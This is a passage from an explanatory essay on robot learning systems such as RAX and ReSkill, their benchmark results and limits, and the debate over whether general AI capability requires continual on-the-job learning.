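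In several of the benchmarks, the simulator also pauses while the program calculates its next movement. A real glass would keep slipping during that time, so a program that does well in simulation may still react too slowly in a kitchen.

Model fees for all the experiments came to more than $100,000, but the finished programs are much cheaper to run. One for making toast, for example, needed 3–7 seconds of computation per attempt, compared with 17 minutes of deliberation for the agent's first success. Such practice therefore makes most sense for jobs that a robot will repeat many times or skills that many robots can share.

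### Tidying a room with stored skills

The tidying test came closer to the skill reuse that general capability requires. A wheeled robot with two arms had to move a chair out of the way, stack two cups, put the cups and a banana in a basket, lift the basket onto a cabinet, tuck the chair under the table and put a box on another cabinet. In earlier sessions, agents had stored skills for moving the chair, stacking cups, lifting the basket and carrying the box, but not for putting the cups and banana in the basket.

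The robot completed all six stages in each of three trials, although the third took 98 minutes. The agent called the stored programs and wrote new code to connect them. It changed about 25 of the more than 1,200 lines in the basket and box programs so that they used a measured cabinet edge. After two failed grasps, it also changed the chair program to reach 4 cm deeper. It saved a new routine for reaching with the hand, which it then used for both the chair and the cups.

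An operator reset the room before each trial, gave advice such as "lift first", and restarted the robot after faults. In the first trial, the robot's base hit a cabinet. The agent itself used camera images to determine whether each stage had succeeded.

The trials show that an agent can connect stored skills in a new sequence and repair them as it goes, but Huang and colleagues report no matching trial without the library, so it is unclear how much the library helped. An agent that started with an empty library might have needed many more hours, or it might have written simpler programs for this one room.

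### ReSkill and the search for the faulty part

*ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on finding out which part of a task the robot can't yet do. The system represents a task as a graph of steps. Each step specifies a skill, the objects involved, the conditions for starting and finishing, a limit on attempts, and what to do after a success, a failure or an unclear result. When a task fails, a coding agent looks for the earliest step that went wrong and changes either that step's skill or the order of the steps.

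These repairs are usually small. Across 774 revisions, the median change affected three functions (named blocks of code) in a program of 578. In one series of tests, the robot had to put four tools into matching slots, and at first it succeeded in 20 of 40 layouts. The agent improved the grasps and added a check for tilted tools, followed by a push on the raised side. After several revisions, the robot succeeded in 38 of 40. The system had rejected two earlier changes to how the robot placed the pliers because they made the whole task less reliable.

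On ten RoboDojo tasks, average success rose from 30.0% for the first complete programs to 86.2% for the final ones. These figures come from the eight layouts per task that the agent used for development, so some of the improvement may be specific to those layouts.

The final programs also averaged 83.6% over 337 further attempts, but Sun and colleagues had used some of those attempts to choose the programs. This can inflate a score. Suppose ten versions of a program each have a true success rate of 80%, and a developer tests each on eight layouts. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

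1 − (1 − 0.8⁸)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

A developer who kept the best version and reported its score would probably claim a 100% success rate for a program that fails one time in five. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their figure does not come from an independent final test, which would require running the programs on new layouts after choosing them.

The real-robot trials are stronger evidence, because Sun and colleagues fixed the programs beforehand. The robot succeeded in 62 of 80 trials (77.5%) across eight tasks, compared with 72 of 80 in simulated copies of the same scenes. The programs ran without calling a large language model, but the researchers used one human demonstration per task to build each simulation. The robot succeeded nine times out of ten at simple tasks such as putting an apple in a bowl, but only four out of ten at sweeping a block into a dustpan.

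For comparison, Sun and colleagues cite public results in which GPT-6 Astra averaged 36.0% on the ten RoboDojo tasks when it chose the movements itself, without practice. The conditions differed, so the comparison is only rough. Speed is another reason to write programs in advance, since Astra averaged 11.5–18.6 seconds per decision in its standard configurations in a separate study they cite.

RAX and ReSkill both used Claude Opus 5.5 for much or all of their development, and both did well on RoboDojo, though on different tasks. This makes it less likely that the basic approach works only in one laboratory. However, each system's scores come from the researchers who built it, and the other system's results don't independently confirm them.

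### Does copied code mean reused skill?

Sun and colleagues measured reuse by comparing functions across tasks. In the ten main tasks, 19% of the 611 task-specific functions were identical to a function in another task. In four tasks added later, 39% of the 345 task-specific functions were. The agent evidently copied more once it had more working programs.

But many of the copied functions calculate joint angles or check whether the arm can reach a point, and an engineer might have supplied these useful functions in a standard library from the start. Two programs can also share a function without it making either more successful. Sun and colleagues could have tested whether reuse helps by having an agent write programs for the four later tasks with and without access to the earlier programs, using the same number of attempts.

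*ASPIRE* (2026), the rival coding agent on LIBERO-Pro, provides a more direct test of transfer. It stores repairs to robot programs, along with signs of the failure each one fixes. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers built a library from 90 tasks and then applied it to ten longer ones without further debugging. ASPIRE succeeded in 22.6% of attempts with the objects moved. RAX scored 51.2% on those tasks before practising with moved objects, but it had already practised each task in its original layout. The stored repairs therefore helped a little at best, and the robot still needed practice on the tasks themselves. The ASPIRE result also has no comparison without the library, and it used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

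### When geometry is not enough

Geometry written into a program works best when the robot can measure an object's shape and the object stays rigid. Small measurement errors can make it fail. One version of ReSkill's program for storing tools succeeded in 41 of 47 attempts with accurate depth measurements, while another succeeded in 2 of 32 with less accurate ones. ReSkill also went a long time without fully succeeding at sliding a laptop into a slot about 3 mm wider than the laptop, because its library had no similar skill to start from.

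Some of RAX's results show that a program can handle more than rigid objects in open space. RAX wiped up soy sauce with a wet towel by pressing 12 mm below the measured contact height. When the operator asked it to use paper towels, it kept the wiping program unchanged and added code for pulling out and throwing away the sheets. It removed the stain in both wet trials, but the agent had to supervise the removal of leftover paper.

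RAX also put steel pegs into holes with 0.1 mm of clearance, using touch to find the edges and entering with one corner first. The full run took about 55 minutes. A person supervised the agent, and the operator taped down the board. The robot never did this task with an unattended program, and the agent did not try the tightest holes, which had 0.02 mm of clearance.

Eight of the 18 failures on Sun and colleagues' real robot happened during contact, mainly because the brush lost the block or a block slipped as it passed between the hands. The team suggests that an agent should learn when to stop editing code and train a small policy instead. ENPIRE, another 2026 system, described by Huang and colleagues, already combines coding with policy training. Its coding agents reset the scene, run trials and train policies on a group of two-armed robots. Training a policy could help a robot react better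 to contact, but it would bring back the problem of changing a network without losing its earlier skills.

### Updating a skill without breaking others

An update that improves a skill in one setting can make it worse in another, so a robot in long-term use needs a way to test new versions and return to old ones. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, tested such a system in simulation, with skills stored as trained networks. A new version had to pass a trial before it could replace the old one. The trial stopped all twelve bad versions that they deliberately introduced, but it also rejected 22.5% of the good versions.

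A separate program looked for drops in performance after an update, so that the robot could go back to the previous version. It caught nine of twelve drops, so a robot that relied only on this program would have kept using some faulty skills.

Their safety filter shows that a high safety score doesn't mean a robot is useful. On five of six tasks, the filter prevented 98–100% of rule violations by discarding the robot's actions, and the robot completed none of the tasks.

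Qin and colleagues also tested leaving out a skill's stopping condition. They had four policies, each trained on the whole task, take turns according to a clock. Among attempts that reached the correct final position, the robot still held it at the end in only 2.3%, compared with 73.4% for a single policy with the same total training. Restoring the stopping condition improved the result in every repeat of the experiment.

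Programs are easier to check than neural networks because a person can compare two versions line by line. Qin and colleagues make this point about CaP-X, a benchmark for coding agents that control robots. ASPIRE's programs run on the same software. A repair enters *ASPIRE*'s shared library only after a second agent reproduces it from the written proposal alone. RAX keeps each session's changes separate until it has checked the code and the record of a successful run.

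Older tasks may fail even if the new version of a skill runs successfully. When several tasks call the same stored skill, they all benefit from a repair, but a new fault can break them all. ReSkill often copies a skill into another task's program instead, which protects the old task from later changes, but any fault in the old task's copy remains until somebody repairs that too.

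## Does general capability depend on solving these problems?

RAX and ReSkill let robots practise, store programs and repair them while the language model that writes the programs stays frozen. If systems like these could eventually do most work, general capability might not need a deeper solution to the three problems. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. General capability includes learning a job while doing it, doing physical work and building on earlier skills.
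2. Current systems lack these abilities.
3. Workarounds, such as notes and skill libraries, don't make up for them.
4. More training of the present kind won't supply them either.

If all four are true, general capability can't be reached without new methods. The conclusion doesn't specify how long it will take to find them or whether people or machines will do so. Dwarkesh Patel comes closest to defending the whole argument, though he applies it mostly to office work.

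### Must a general system learn on the job?

Physical work is part of general capability by definition. Learning on the job is less clearly part of it, because a system might be deployed with all the knowledge the job requires.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks this is the wrong picture of general intelligence. In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligence as an eager, very able 15-year-old who knows little at first and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor.

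Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that no system could know enough in advance. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Sutton told his interviewers, for example, that no simulated data could show him what they were thinking. Under this hypothesis, every system relies on rough approximations and has to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

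Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for every small part of their job. His example is a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. When she described this at a dinner, an AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks this overlooks the fact that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way.

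These arguments show that a general system has to adapt to circumstances its developers didn't foresee, but not that it has to change its weights to do so. A frozen model might adapt to the laboratory by looking at twenty labelled slides each morning. In a June 2025 reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt also objected that something other than learning on the job was holding AI back at most useful tasks. In software engineering, agents at the time couldn't match what a person does in three hours, which is too short for months of experience at a firm to explain the difference. The first premise is therefore true of general capability in the broad sense, but some of the learning it requires might fit in a context window.

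### Which abilities are missing?

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, complained in October 2025 that AI agents couldn't use computers and had no continual learning. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said, according to Fortune (2025). The complaint about computer use is now out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark.

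The first has held up better. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from August 2026, agents still learn from their users only through software that stores text files and inserts them into the context window. The results can be clumsy. For example, Claude, using its memory system, might end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, distinguish two kinds of learning that current AI keeps apart. System A learns from observation, as a language model does when it learns to predict text, and System B learns from action, as a child does when learning to walk. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, observation alone can't distinguish causes from correlations, while learning from action takes an enormous amount of trial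 and error. In people and animals, the two constantly help each other. In AI, engineers decide what data to collect and how to combine the two kinds of learning, and they rebuild the model when it fails. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose a System M that would use internal signals to switch between them.

RAX already does a little of this, since its coding agent decided when to look, when to move the arm and when to write a program. But people chose the tasks and limited the practice. Current systems also have partial versions of the other two abilities. π0.7 often succeeded at unfamiliar physical tasks, and RAX combined stored skills in a new order. "Lack" is therefore too strong in the second premise, and "have only unreliable or expensive versions of" would be accurate.

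### Can workarounds close the gap?

Nathan Lambert expects scaled systems to become indistinguishable from human learners, and thinks researchers are drawn to continual learning because it is an attractive puzzle. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests practical fixes for several of Patel's complaints. For example, to keep Claude Code from undoing an earlier improvement, he suggests writing the reason for the improvement in a comment beside the code, where the agent will see it before changing anything.

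He also thinks Patel underestimates how much training human employees need. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and employees in many other jobs earn their firms nothing for years. Patel had spent a little over 100 hours on his AI tools. A company that put years of work into one AI "employee", with its own training and tools, might get much better results.

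A doctor's training prepares her for many situations that nobody taught her about, while a specialized AI may handle only what its builders included in its training. The time and money needed for each new lesson therefore matter. Patel says that a worker does a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and on context learned at work. If each took an engineer two days to train, replacing one worker would take 200 days of engineering, and some of the tasks would have changed by the end. If an agent could prepare each lesson itself for ten dollars, all hundred would cost $1,000. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that an automated training loop run by an AI could probably handle Patel's podcasting tasks, but nobody had turned this into an easy product.

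Patel himself stated the opposing case well in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). People often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become useful. If a context window could hold those six months of experience, the model might never need to change its weights. The essay *When Memories Get Good* similarly predicts that better use of notes and long contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

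Patel isn't persuaded. He argues that a model can't keep adding the experience of more and more users to its context, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalize. Models also tend to do worse with long contexts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle. Patel also considers frozen weights wasteful. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing goes to serving users, and little of that work improves the model.

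The first of these reasons is weak, because an accountant's assistant needs only the history of one firm. Compression is a better reason, because having a long record of practice is not the same as having practised. But Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software let it keep its own reasoning, so poor workarounds can make a frozen model look less able than it is. The best test would give two equally capable models the same job for six months, one with excellent notes and the other with regular weight updates. Without such a test, the third premise is plausible for skills that are hard to describe and doubtful for much office work.

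Mowshowitz separately claims that models without continual learning could still transform the economy. Patel thought in June 2025 that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped completely. Both could be right, since losing a fifth of office jobs would transform the economy by most standards but wouldn't require any system to have general capability.

### Would more training be enough?

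People need far less data than AI models do. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as much.

He argues that larger networks can't make up the difference. The Chinchilla study, which DeepMind published in 2022, found that the loss of a language model roughly follows

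L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer divides a computing budget between N and D in the best way, the second term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the third. An infinitely large network would reduce the second term to zero. The third term could then be 1.82 times as large without raising the loss, so the model would need less data by a factor of

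1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. Either number is tiny compared with 50,000.

The calculation shows that size alone won't make this kind of training as efficient as human learning, though better training methods could change the constants. The comparison also counts only words, while children learn from sight, touch and sound too. Evolution may also have given them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped how people learn them. Since people also learn those well, he suspects they have a better general method of learning.

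Reinforcement learning is inefficient when the only feedback on a long attempt is whether it succeeded, because that provides at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. More frequent feedback would help. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and Sutskever expects AI developers to make more use of such intermediate judgements.

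Patel adds that a task has to be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a program, but they can't all argue the same court case, and a business may take years to show whether its founder made good decisions. AI companies are betting that training on grindable tasks will also teach models to handle tasks that aren't grindable. Sutskever doubts it. He compares current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to a student who practises for 100 hours, does well, and will probably have the better career.

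Optimists reply that developers train a model once and then use it billions of times, so inefficient training may be affordable. How quickly the model learns during a session matters more to users, and this has improved. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most ARC-AGI-3 levels. This is strong evidence against the fourth premise for short, well-defined problems, although outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more training and how much from new methods.

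Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, suggests that running many copies of a model could also make up for slow learning. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he imagines a model that needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. With 10,000 copies, each would need only a tenth of the experience a person needs. This could work for bookkeeping, but Kokotajlo accepts that it wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

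### Why train models to use spreadsheets?

Patel's December essay also notes that AI companies pay for training environments that teach AI systems to navigate websites and build financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might use before starting work. If AI systems will soon learn on the job too, he argues, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

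He considers the reply that it is cheaper to teach a skill once in training than to have every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers but thinks people who make this argument underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. Another reply is that a company that expected human-like learning in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel in the meantime. The spending is therefore weak evidence about when on-the-job learning will arrive.

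### Sholto Douglas's prediction for 2026

According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through changes to the weights may be closer than people assume.

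Douglas's prediction is hard to score because "satisfying" has no agreed meaning. If it means that a model can spend six months in a job and improve as a person would, no clear example had been published by December 2026. The experiments in which a model's weights changed involved small models or short sequences of tasks. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores came from learning within a game. In October, Physical Intelligence's customers were still collecting demonstrations and fine-tuning models for each new job.

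The coding company Cursor comes closer. Javed counts two of its models as examples of continual learning because the company collects data from many users and then updates the weights in one batch. He considers this inefficient for someone who wants to teach the model something specific, since the same update has to serve thousands of other users. On a looser reading that accepts good notes and regular updates, Douglas was partly right. He may also have known of unpublished work, but that can't count as success until somebody can examine it.

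He also predicted that robotics would "start working much, much faster than people expect". That prediction has held up better. Benjie Holson, for example, has cut his estimate for home robots from at least fifteen years to at least six. But most of the impressive results are still on tasks the robots have practised.

### Frozen models have kept improving

Since Patel published his first essay in June 2025, models with frozen weights have gone from being useful programming assistants to solving research-level mathematics problems. This suggests that frozen weights are not a serious obstacle to every kind of progress.

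Patel can reply that he would expect progress in mathematics and programming, because both are easy to check and to attempt repeatedly. His explanation would be hard to defend if models became equally good at work that nobody can replay, such as running a business for several years. He also expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build realistic copies of websites to practise on. The gains in mathematics and software are therefore evidence against the claim that frozen weights slow all progress, but not against the claim that frozen weights block general capability.

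More awkwardly for Patel, he keeps finding new obstacles. He admits that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realized. He expects this to happen again. He predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that models will still lack some other ability they need to automate all knowledge work.

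### Could automated research remove the obstacles?

Even if general capability depends on solving these problems, AI systems might solve them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI could first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and then design a learning method that needs little data. A shortage of training data would slow this process but not stop it.

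Patel doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover a learning method that people have sought for most of a century. But inventors don't need the abilities they give their inventions. People who were poor at arithmetic could still design calculators. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems only have to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is 10–20 years away at the current pace, he suggests, automation a few years from now might compress the remaining 5–15 years into 1–3. Patel's objection is more persuasive if research depends on learning from a few ambiguous results, which these models do badly.

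*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that leading AI companies say their models will soon be able to do so. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although people supervised the work and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development.

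These findings are compatible. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With s = 0.26, even infinitely fast AI would make research only 1.35 times as fast. A twofold acceleration requires AI to take over at least half the work, and Kokotajlo's fivefold acceleration requires at least 80%. The formula is crude because it assumes the remaining work stays the same. AI might reduce that work by finding better experiments, or add to it by producing results that people have to check.

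Anthropic's reported share of automated work rose quickly, so the absence of a twofold acceleration in September is weak evidence about 2028. Still, that share, though large, had not yet brought enough acceleration to remove the obstacles. Robotics research may also speed up less than language model research, because someone still has to run trials on real hardware.

### Which forecasts can be compared?

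Some forecasts that seem to disagree are about different things. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's expectation, from March 2025, of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. "Powerful AI" requires, among other things, intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A system could have that ability and still forget everything between sessions, so this forecast isn't comparable with a forecast of when AI will learn on the job as humans do.

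In June 2025, Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was a video editor who understands his preferences after six months. Kokotajlo gave the same chance of this happening by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on an earlier date than Patel's but wanted to settle the details first.

Patel and Kokotajlo differ by four years mainly because they disagree about automated research, since Kokotajlo agreed with much of the rest of the essay. Neither had changed his view much by December. Patel expected companies to release early versions of continual learning in 2026 and thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Kokotajlo still expected automated research to speed up the solution, but later than *AI 2027* had described.

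Karpathy's estimate of about a decade overlaps with Patel's range but covers more than continual learning. Willison (2025) points out that Karpathy was talking about an agent that resembles an employee or intern. Such an agent also needs to use computers well and handle images and sound, so it could arrive later than continual learning. He has also said that the field is "three or four or five" important papers away from solving continual learning, which doesn't translate into a date.

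### Are the three problems really one?

All three problems might come from a single weakness, the inability to learn something new from little experience. Patel makes this case for robotics, arguing that existing hardware can already do a lot of useful work, since people can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. A policy that learned as efficiently, he argues, wouldn't need recordings from thousands of homes. Sutskever similarly said in 2025 that training a real robot to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person seemed "very out of reach". GEN-1.5's attempts after one demonstration and RAX's success with the air fryer after 75 minutes have since narrowed that gap, but only for some tasks.

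Skill reuse fits this account too, because better reuse is one way to learn from less experience. Javed thinks current systems can't form new abstractions from experience and plan with them, as athletes do when they invent names for very particular movements.

Retention fits less well, because a system can learn quickly and forget just as quickly. Astra can master a new game in one session and have to learn it again in the next. The two-weight network from the discussion of forgetting shows why faster learning doesn't help with retention. It needed many steps to learn task B with a step size of 0.1. With a step size of 0.2, it learns B perfectly from a single example, but its output on task A still falls from 5 to 2.6, the same drop as after slow training.

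Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed method gives every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly move, and regularly adds new units, as continual backpropagation does. In the two-weight network, the best choice is to change only w₂, from 1 to −0.5. The network then learns B in one step, and its output on A falls to 3.5 instead of 2.6. Some forgetting remains because no choice of positive step sizes can protect A completely. The method may work much better in a large network, which has many more places to store something new. Javed says the method requires training a new model from scratch, and he and Sutton hope to show results within a couple of years.

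Solving one of these problems would help with the others to different degrees. A system that learned from very little experience would need far fewer robot demonstrations, but it could still overwrite old skills. A robot that never forgot a skill could accumulate them, but it would not learn new ones faster. Better skill reuse would help most when a new task resembled old ones. None of these advances would fix hardware limits, such as a gripper too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.
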